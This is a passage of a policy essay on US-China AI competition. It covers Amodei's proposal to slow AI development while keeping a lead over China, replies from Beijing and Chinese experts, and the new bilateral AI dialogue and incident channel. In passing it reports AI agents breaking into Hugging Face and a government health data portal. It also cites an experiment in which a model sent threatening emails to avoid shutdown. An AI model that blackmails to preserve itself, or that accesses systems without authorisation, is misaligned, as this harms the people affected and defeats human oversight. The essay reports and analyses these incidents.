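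On chips, he was asking for tighter limits than President Trump has set. NDTV reports that Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment, but has been open to selling China a less advanced Nvidia chip, the H200. Beijing has avoided buying it in order to develop its own industry. Washington has also held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation.

The other executives' position on China is less clear. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the essay in general terms, but TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* notes that none of them addressed the essay's proposals on China. Those proposals are Amodei's and Anthropic's, and it would be wrong to attribute them to everyone who wants a slowdown.

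### Why he combines a slowdown with a lead

Amodei wrote that America and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He fears that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate democracies militarily. He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" because it provides "breathing room", in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

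A simple model shows how much room. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead, and Chinese companies normally advance just as fast. The American companies then slow to a fraction *p* of their normal speed, while the Chinese continue at a fraction *c* of theirs. China draws level after *L*/(*c* − *p*) months. By then, the American companies are behind their original schedule by

$$\frac{(1-p)\,L}{c-p}$$

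months, which is the extra time for safety work. The table assumes that American companies go at half speed.

| American lead | Chinese speed during the slowdown | China draws level after | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Full | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Full | 24 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
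| 6 months | Half, under an agreement | Never | No fixed limit |

If China doesn't slow down at all, the Americans can gain only as much time as their lead, however gradually or sharply they slow down. Amodei wants an extra year or two but thinks Chinese models are generally only six to twelve months behind. Using up the entire lead, which he doesn't want to do, would barely give him one year. He needs a longer lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement, and he asks for all three.

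If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down even without a deal, because they learn so much from the American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distill American models, adopt methods that others have already tested, buy similar training data more cheaply, or pick up ideas as researchers talk. A slower leader would give them less to follow, as in the table's fourth row. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American ones. If this estimate is right, the United States might not need a deal with Beijing to regulate its own companies. But the estimate relies partly on China being short of chips, so it doesn't show that export controls are unnecessary.

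### What the measures are worth to American companies

Amodei was open about wanting to protect the industry's position, writing that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Each of his requests could also help Anthropic and OpenAI compete commercially with cheaper Chinese models.

| Measure | How it could help Anthropic and OpenAI | What limits the benefit |
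|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips, equipment and rented computing | Chinese rivals can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers | Anyone can still run a published Chinese model on their own chips |
| Stop unauthorised distillation | Rivals have to pay for research they now partly copy | They can still learn from American companies in other ways |
| Slow down by no more than the lead | American models stay better than the free ones | The gap narrows during the slowdown |
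| Reach a verified agreement | Chinese rivals slow down too | Inspectors would also examine American companies |

Open-weight models are the main commercial threat. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the investment bank JPMorgan, which thinks that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and another Chinese model released last summer came close to the best American models but were free to download and much cheaper to run.

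China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, partly because it is hard to make money from a model anyone can download. Their revenue understates the threat they pose, which is easier to see in prices, because a free model can force a competitor to charge less even if it earns its developer nothing. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American companies, but notes that their lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones.

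Anthropic was asking for these measures before Amodei asked anyone to slow down. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company urged tighter export controls and complained that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Amodei had supported chip restrictions since at least 2024, so the case for pacing can't be why he first wanted them. It gave him another argument for a policy he already supported, so Chinese suspicion of this half of the plan is quite reasonable.

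### Replies from the government and the Global Times

The Chinese government replied most directly on 14 September, when a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about the essay. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He was criticising how Amodei talked about China, and in the published quotation he did not say whether AI could escape human control.

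The commerce ministry focused on the distillation accusation. It called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". KNBA treats these remarks as a reply to the FBI and two other agencies, which had made the accusation a few days before the essay, while Stan presents them as a response to the essay itself.

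Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in a state magazine on 13 September. According to TVN24, he named Claude and an OpenAI cybersecurity model as examples of new threats and claimed they were being used as weapons. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The article came out a day after Amodei's essay, so he had probably written it before the essay appeared, and it is better evidence of existing suspicion than of a response to it.

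The harshest reply came the same day from the Global Times, a state-run tabloid. Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, quotes its editorial, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper alleged three aims:

- to curb China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies"
- to preserve American dominance of advanced technology
- to exclude China from the global governance of AI.

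The essay supports the first two charges quite well, since Amodei openly wanted to restrict China's technology and keep the American lead. The third charge is much weaker, because he also wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China. A critic could still say that he wanted China to join the agreement only after the United States had secured its advantage.

The Decoder, a Western technology site, had compared an earlier essay by Amodei to a "Cold War playbook" in June, before the comparison was made in Beijing. The Global Times objected to Amodei's remedy but didn't dismiss the danger he described. It argued that excluding China would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control", which suggests that it accepted at least part of his warning or found it useful to say so.

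### The experts the newspaper interviewed

Three days later, the Global Times published Qi's article with the views of three commentators. Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry expert, thought American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said, and predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that protects investors' interests, and a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous spending hadn't given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that other countries would do to them what they would do to others.

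Their opinions are a poor guide to what Chinese AI researchers think, because none of the three works on AI safety and a state newspaper chose whom to interview and which remarks to print. Qi supports Ma's point by citing a Stanford index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models is 2.7 per cent. This may be consistent with the estimate of six months or more, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

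Ma predicted that no company would slow down. That now looks too strong, because Anthropic postponed its next training run two months later, though outsiders have to take the length of the delay largely on trust.

Li's explanation fits Anthropic less well than it fits some of its rivals. Anthropic's sales were already large, so it had little need for an excuse, though it had also made enormous commitments to buy computing power. Li would also have to show that investors wanted a slowdown, but AI shares fell when Amodei proposed one.

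### A DeepSeek engineer's objection

People who build AI in China also have their own reasons to distrust Anthropic. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level software at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else gets a much weaker version. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share theirs, and compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

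The comparison is outrageous, but the post isn't a defence of the Chinese government. Liu agrees that AI is becoming powerful and expects it to match him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build it even if he stopped. American executives give the same excuse for continuing to race, and it is no better or worse coming from him. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about who should have the technology, since Amodei's worst case includes an authoritarian government having the best AI and his own includes Anthropic having it.

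Comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive, according to Zhang, and several Chinese media outlets covered it sympathetically. Commenters on a viral post are hardly representative, but Zhang considers the reaction important because Chinese technologists have traditionally felt close to their American colleagues. She thinks they are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

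### AI risk as a strategic contest

A more careful Chinese argument about motives had appeared a year earlier. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that countries sign declarations about shared dangers and then go back to competing because defining the risk has itself become a strategic contest. Dong Ting works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and first published the essay in China Daily, another state newspaper.

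Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, whereas anyone can measure the dangers of nuclear weapons, such as the size of the blast. So whoever gets their definition of the main risk accepted gains influence over what the rules cover. If the main danger comes from frontier models, the American companies that make them become essential partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to discuss ethics and trustworthiness, where it can build on its experience of regulating data. Companies also emphasise the problems they are best at solving.

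Unlike the Global Times, Dong applies this to China as well. When China calls AI safety a "global public good", Dong writes, it is challenging Western dominance and promoting a system with several centres of power. Everyone has a strategic interest in the definition, so pointing out Amodei's interest doesn't settle whose definition is best.

The argument explains well why an American company would make rogue agents its top priority, while a developing country might choose access to computing power. But Dong goes too far in claiming that people now construct the story about risk first and deduce the technical threats afterwards. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about losing control of machines long before there was an AI industry, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, even if governments disagree about how important that attack was. Dong accepts that technical research and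 practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risk, and suggests letting countries try different systems of regulation and learn from the results.

### Whether containment explains limits at home

Containing China seems unlikely to have been Amodei's main purpose, because he also asked for limits on American companies, which export controls don't require. Anthropic had asked for export controls in July without calling for a slowdown, and many people in Washington already agreed. NDTV notes that Trump and Amodei both want to stop China from catching up, even as Trump attacks Amodei over slowing down. Amodei's call for a slowdown annoyed Trump, whose support he needed for the export controls.

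His November plan fits the theory even less well. A law that could stop Anthropic's next training run, or keep it from using a new model for months, would give Chinese companies time to catch up without directly holding them back. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite accusation to the Global Times. Each accusation covers only part of the plan, since Leavy objects to the limits on American companies and the newspaper objects to the limits on Chinese ones.

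A defender of the Chinese view could reply that American companies never have to fall behind. Under the September essay's proposal, they would slow down only as far as their lead permits, and would speed up again if China got closer. This explains why Amodei limited the sacrifice, but not why a company interested only in containing China would volunteer to make one.

Zhang offers an explanation for both parts of the plan. She describes telling a Chinese acquaintance at a conference in Seoul that Amodei thinks liberal democracy is the better system, that AI may greatly increase national power, and that democracies should therefore stay ahead. The acquaintance, who has worked around AI for years, asked whether that was really the whole reason. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing are right to study American companies' finances, but often miss how sincerely Americans hold such beliefs.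 Someone who fears both an authoritarian government with powerful AI and the AI itself would want both export controls and a slowdown. Amodei was still asking for both in November, when he wrote that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

His sincerity need not reassure Beijing. Restricting China's access to chips does the same damage to its industry whether the motive is conviction or money, and someone acting out of conviction may be harder to bargain with.

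### Ding's criticism of Anthropic's assumptions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, thinks Anthropic is wrong about the AI competition between the United States and China. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he criticises a paper the company published in May, four months before Amodei's call for a slowdown. The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls, disrupted distillation and kept its advantage in computing power, and democracies set the rules. In the other, it has failed to act and Chinese companies have caught up.

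Ding first questions the timeline. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, but the decisive year has since become 2028. Ding says people have told him since 2017 that such AI is two years away. The forecast may still prove right, but a policy that makes sense only if the next two years are decisive needs a better basis than a repeatedly postponed date.

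Ding also doubts that a better model quickly makes a country stronger. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies of similar breadth, including electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. China isn't unusually quick to adopt technology either. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

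The case for export controls depends on how long the contest lasts, because their drawbacks appear later than their benefits. If AI decides the balance of power by 2028, delaying Chinese companies by two years could be decisive. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own advanced chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to do so. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests this is already happening.

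Ding's history is a weaker answer to the warnings about loss of control. Armies and businesses take years to adopt a technology because people have to reorganise their work around it, but a swarm of agents can break into other people's computers without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Ding briefly considers whether self-improving AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, but he was writing before the attack on Hugging Face and before METR found that progress inside Anthropic had sped up. His argument therefore weakens Amodei's case for restricting China more than it weakens Amodei's case for slowing down. If a few months' lead gives China little real power, American companies can also slow down for longer.

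In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds a similar tension in the September essay. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became so powerful that those things no longer mattered.

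### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big that lead had to be. Nobody had a clear answer. Without one, Qian argues, "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason not to regulate.

Qian thinks many of the reasons people give for fearing that China will suddenly catch up have little to do with frontier models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Qian also points out that one obvious way to widen the lead is to let American AI improve itself faster. A government that followed Amodei's advice to make the lead as large as possible could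 therefore encourage the process he wants to slow down.

Restrictions could also make an agreement less likely. Anthropic's May paper claims that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety when the US lead is secure. Ding thinks tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if chips turn out to be useful for verifying what developers are doing. American inspectors would learn little from devices built into American chips if Chinese companies had stopped using those chips. Ding allows that the controls might still be worth it, but wants Anthropic to admit this drawback.

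Amodei's language about China may not help. A freelance policy adviser, in a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". But hostile language doesn't necessarily prevent a deal. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed a treaty with it to scrap missiles in 1987.

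The harder problem is what each side would get from an agreement. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KNBA that both countries want to make sure the other can't cut off their technology, and that Beijing will ask what cooperation means while Washington restricts China's computing power. A country that is behind has a reason to want the leader to slow down, but much less reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. By the arithmetic above, doubling a six-month lead would buy six more months for safety work, while an agreed slowdown by both countries would have no fixed limit. If the controls prevented that agreement, they would reduce the total time available for safety work.

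## Concern about loss of control inside China, and talks with the United States

Some of China's leading computer scientists have described the danger of losing control of AI for years. Most of them are professors with no frontier model to sell, which weakens critics' case that the companies invented the concern. The scientists' warnings also give American negotiators a starting point, because an agreement to slow down is possible only if Chinese officials see some danger in going fast.

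### What Chinese scientists have said since 2015

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might surpass people and keep improving itself. He was mostly hopeful, though he admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. A 2021 paper he wrote with Gao Wen and five others, "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", is much more pessimistic. They argued that a self-improving system could far surpass human intelligence, and that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures.

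I. J. Good had made much of this argument in 1965. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, thinks the paper mattered because of Gao's influence. Gao directs a major state laboratory and advises the government. When Sheehan wrote, Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders.

The paper offers little help in preventing loss of control. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang and two of his colleagues, calls the paper meandering and perhaps confused. The researchers propose giving machines human values through algorithms that imitate natural selection, but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and conclude that the only way is to emulate a whole human brain. The paper is still good evidence that influential Chinese scientists took the danger seriously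 before ChatGPT existed.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including Xue Lan, a leading scholar of technology policy who advises the Chinese government. They warned that unchecked AI could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

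Yao and three other Chinese scientists then attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings with Western colleagues. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for developers, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, both advised on Bengio's international safety report. Zhang and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, and Huang signed the pause letter.

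American work on AI influenced these scientists' views. Fu (2025) reports in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* that Yao illustrated the danger with a model that sent executives threatening emails to avoid a shutdown. His example sounds very much like Anthropic's blackmail experiment. So the Chinese warnings are only partly independent evidence that the danger is real.

Warnings from Chinese scientists are better evidence against the strategic-motive argument. Sheehan observes that academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, while Chinese executives are less eager or able to shape the debate. A professor at Tsinghua gains nothing from Anthropic's valuation. Some Chinese scientists have other interests, though. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai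 AI Laboratory, which does a lot of safety research and would benefit from more funding for it.

### What the Chinese words mean

A translation can make a Chinese statement sound closer to Amodei's warnings than it is, or further away.

| Chinese term | Usual translation | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | Safety | It also means security, which in official use includes control of politically sensitive content |
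| 可控 (*kekong*) | Controllable | Leaders may mean that China controls the technology, as well as that people control the system |
| 失控 (*shikong*) | Loss of control | It is an everyday word for anything out of control, such as a skidding car |
| 误用 (*wuyong*) | Accident | It literally means "mistaken use", in contrast to deliberate misuse, 滥用 (*lanyong*) |
| 生存性风险 (*shengcunxing fengxian*) | Existential risk | It literally means "risk to survival", so it is close to the English |

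The first term causes the most confusion. The English title of the 2021 paper uses "security risks" where an American researcher would write "safety". For years, senior leaders asked for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan thinks the context suggests they meant national security and Chinese sovereignty over the technology.

Even a clear statement about control may refer to something other than AI escaping human control. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots were about as intelligent as humans, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, and he was most worried then about bias and deepfakes. These are mostly malfunction and misuse, which people can still correct.

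In the 2021 paper, Gao, Huang and their colleagues also blame loss of control on the "uncontrollability of consciousness". English-speaking researchers more often blame a system's goals, because a machine could resist being switched off without being conscious. In places, the paper seems to use "consciousness" to mean something more practical, such as a system's ability to recognise its situation and evade control, so the danger it describes may not depend on whether a machine can be conscious in the philosophical sense.

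### From ethical norms to safety frameworks

The idea reached official documents gradually. In September 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry published non-binding ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. China's first binding rules on AI, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, had little to do with loss of control. They required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but mainly to stop political content and protect citizens' economic and social rights.

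President Xi Jinping used the phrase about human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at a British summit agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI.

A domestic document is better evidence of what the leadership thinks. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee issued a plan for economic and social policy that called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Chinese text again uses the ambiguous word *anquan*, so Sheehan looked at the context. The sentence appears in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while the party deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concludes that the leaders meant large threats to public safety. It is less clear whether they meant loss of control. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and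 international norms, while an article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, called for research on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

That September, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published a more specific document, the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). It covers the possibility that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The second version, published in September 2025, added a principle of guarding against loss of control (防范失控). Chinese regulators have therefore recognised the danger in writing, but the framework is guidance and doesn't require companies to test for it.

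### What Chinese readers saw of four Western essays

Chinese readers can also follow the American debate directly. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays on superintelligence. Duff, a British diplomat, did the study on sabbatical as a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He recorded, among other things, whether each source took a position on the essay it discussed and whether it mentioned US-China competition.

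| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Share that mentioned US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | America should stay ahead through a huge state project | 13 | Not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Not given |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A race between America and China leads to superintelligence | More than 20 | 60% |
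| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings several grave risks that people can defend against | More than 20 | 18% |

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff thinks the last two essays probably reached more than a million readers. About 85 per cent of the sources took no position, and the summaries were often accurate and urgent in tone. AI Era, an influential account on the messaging service WeChat, compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant".

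Writers and editors often removed references to China. Competition with China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" that left out everything about China.

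Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves, because the originals are freely available in China and some sources did discuss the competition. They may have feared trouble, but their readers may also have been more interested in technology than in geopolitics. Many Chinese readers therefore read Amodei's warning in January without his case against their government. The Global Times presented that case to them in September, but showed very little sympathy for his warning.

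The study shows that the idea of losing control of AI circulates freely in China, but it doesn't show how many people believe it, because a neutral summary isn't an endorsement and Duff looked only at sources that had chosen to discuss the essays. He also concluded in May that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. State media attacked Amodei's plan four months later, so that conclusion may be out of date.

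### People who doubt the technology or fear its users

Many prominent people in China think AI is oversold. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, says people exaggerate isolated successes and ignore the conditions that made them possible. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence, calls the field "表面热闹，实质混乱" (lively on the surface, chaotic underneath). He thinks enthusiasm for large models has pushed basic research aside. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, said in April 2025 that large models were still far from being useful tools for production.

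Fu calls this scepticism the prevailing consensus, but his main evidence is a survey published in March 2023, before the release of China's first AI chatbot. He concedes that some experts may have changed their minds since then. He also counts Yao among the sceptics. Yao and Mei both want more caution, but for nearly opposite reasons. Yao fears what AI will be able to do, while Mei doubts that it can do as much as people say.

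Economists have other objections. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University notes that heavy spending on AI hasn't yet raised productivity across the economy, and Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warns that the gains from technology don't trickle down to employment. Xi asked officials in July 2025 whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. These are good reasons not to build too many data centres, but they are less relevant to loss of control, because an agent that is too unreliable to run a factory can still break into a server.

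Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, takes AI's power more seriously but worries mostly about who uses it. In his September article, he warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", The Korea Times reports. He also worried that foreign spies would use it to collect state secrets and personal data, and that it could find weaknesses in important infrastructure. In all these cases the AI does what its user wants, so an official with Chen's priorities might want tighter control over AI in China without caring much about misaligned agents.

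People who accept that AI could escape control may still oppose a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, quotes Gao Wen as saying that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which comes close to describing loss of control. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and mandatory incident reports haven't stopped progress. Xue Lan thought recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he too preferred to focus on how models behave rather than slow their development.

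Their position is coherent if regulators can recognise the dangerous systems in time. Amodei argues for pacing on the grounds that regulators may not be able to, because each generation of models arrives before anyone has understood the last.

### What Chinese companies publish

Sheehan found in 2024 that university groups did much of China's technical research on frontier safety, while its leading AI companies, unlike American ones, published relatively little. Zhipu AI was a partial exception, since its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines and in May 2024 it became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul.

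In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in its AI Safety Index. No American company scored above a C+. The institute acknowledged that its criteria reward voluntary disclosure, which is less common in China, and that Chinese companies already face regulation. Still, a company can comply with content rules and run careful tests in private without giving outsiders any evidence that it tests for loss of control.

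The state-backed laboratories vary a lot in their safety research. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, hasn't produced much safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its director, Zhou, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. This is roughly what Amodei means by pacing, but checking whether the two improve equally would require a common scale for measuring them.

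Zhou also wants developers to "make safe AI" rather than "make AI safe", meaning that they should design safety in from the start. But his laboratory's SafeWork-R1 model doesn't obviously depart from the usual training methods, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

Chinese companies' habit of publishing model weights, which they can't recall afterwards, is also hard to reconcile with serious fear of loss of control.

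### Whether China's safety diplomacy is a trick

Some Americans suspect Beijing of talking about AI danger for its own advantage, as Beijing suspects Anthropic of doing. The stronger version of the argument is that Chinese officials and scientists talk about danger so that American companies will slow down while Chinese ones catch up. Trump came close to this in September when he said that the supposed conspiracy against AI pleased only China. The weaker version is that China talks about safety to gain influence over international rules.

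The strong version explains the scientists' behaviour badly. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, that many come from speeches to audiences in China, and that nobody promoted them abroad. This would be an incompetent way to fool foreigners, and it would mainly have worried the Chinese public. The party's 2024 plan was also a domestic document.

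Beijing's reaction to Amodei doesn't fit the strong version either. If the government was trying to persuade America to slow down, it should have welcomed an American executive who asked for that. State media attacked him instead, although his demand for chip controls gave them another reason to. Gao's remarks in December are more ambiguous. He was arguing that China shouldn't hold back its own industry, and someone who hoped that only America would slow down could say the same.

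There is more evidence for the weaker version. Sheehan writes that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about exclusion from international AI governance, so they had reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not they believed it. The declaration placed no new requirements on them. Xi has also called for a framework for governing AI among developing countries, and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Chinese policy advisers often repeat the party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which doesn't suggest that the government is about to sacrifice growth for safety.

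But wanting influence is compatible with fearing loss of control, as it is for Amodei. Chinese experts also have personal motives, such as a wish to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists, and they generally avoid contradicting party policy in public. Statements that an expert makes before the party has settled its view, or repeats over many years, are therefore more informative than a recent speech that echoes an official slogan. Huang and Yao do fairly well by that test. For the government, the best evidence would be an action that went against its other interests, such as a rule that stopped a leading Chinese company from releasing a model it couldn't control.

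### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have agreed to talk despite these suspicions. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said at the time that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments share this concern about misuse more easily than a fear of their own companies' systems.

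By September the agenda had widened. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent said the two sides had discussed cyberattacks and agents that behave in uncontrolled ways. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for communicating about incidents, though the two sides described these arrangements differently.

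| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Incident channel | For incidents involving "super intelligence" | For AI-related incidents (人工智能相关事件沟通渠道) |
| What the presidents agreed on 19 November | No major military operation without a human being involved | Guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

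CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese usage suggests less enthusiasm for the new term. 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) uses the ordinary word for AI in the names of both the dialogue and the channel, and 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) puts the American term in quotation marks. The White House also uses "super intelligence" for today's technology, so the dialogue isn't limited to the far more capable systems that Altman means by "superintelligence".

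Trade officials run the talks. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place during a round of trade negotiations (*Global Times' China, US hold first dialogue on AI (2026)*). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. This arrangement gets powerful people to pay attention to AI, but it may also make cooperation on AI depend on a trade truce that the two countries have to renew in January.

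The incident channel could matter most for loss of control. If AI agents at a Chinese laboratory escaped a test and shut down an American hospital, American officials might mistake the accident for an attack. A quick message from Beijing could prevent them from retaliating. But Beijing could send the same message to excuse a real attack, so it would have to supply technical evidence that its companies might prefer to keep secret.

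VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely reason for an alert would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia says this has already happened there, when an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones justify an alert. In July, OpenAI took eleven days to notice what its agents were doing, and a hotline between governments could not have carried a warning before then.

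Neither government has published such a threshold. The White House did not say when the channel would start working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither side had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A week earlier, Bessent had said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would help even if they never agreed to slow down, because a better test for deception is useful to both.

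The rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which was one of Amodei's requests, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition".

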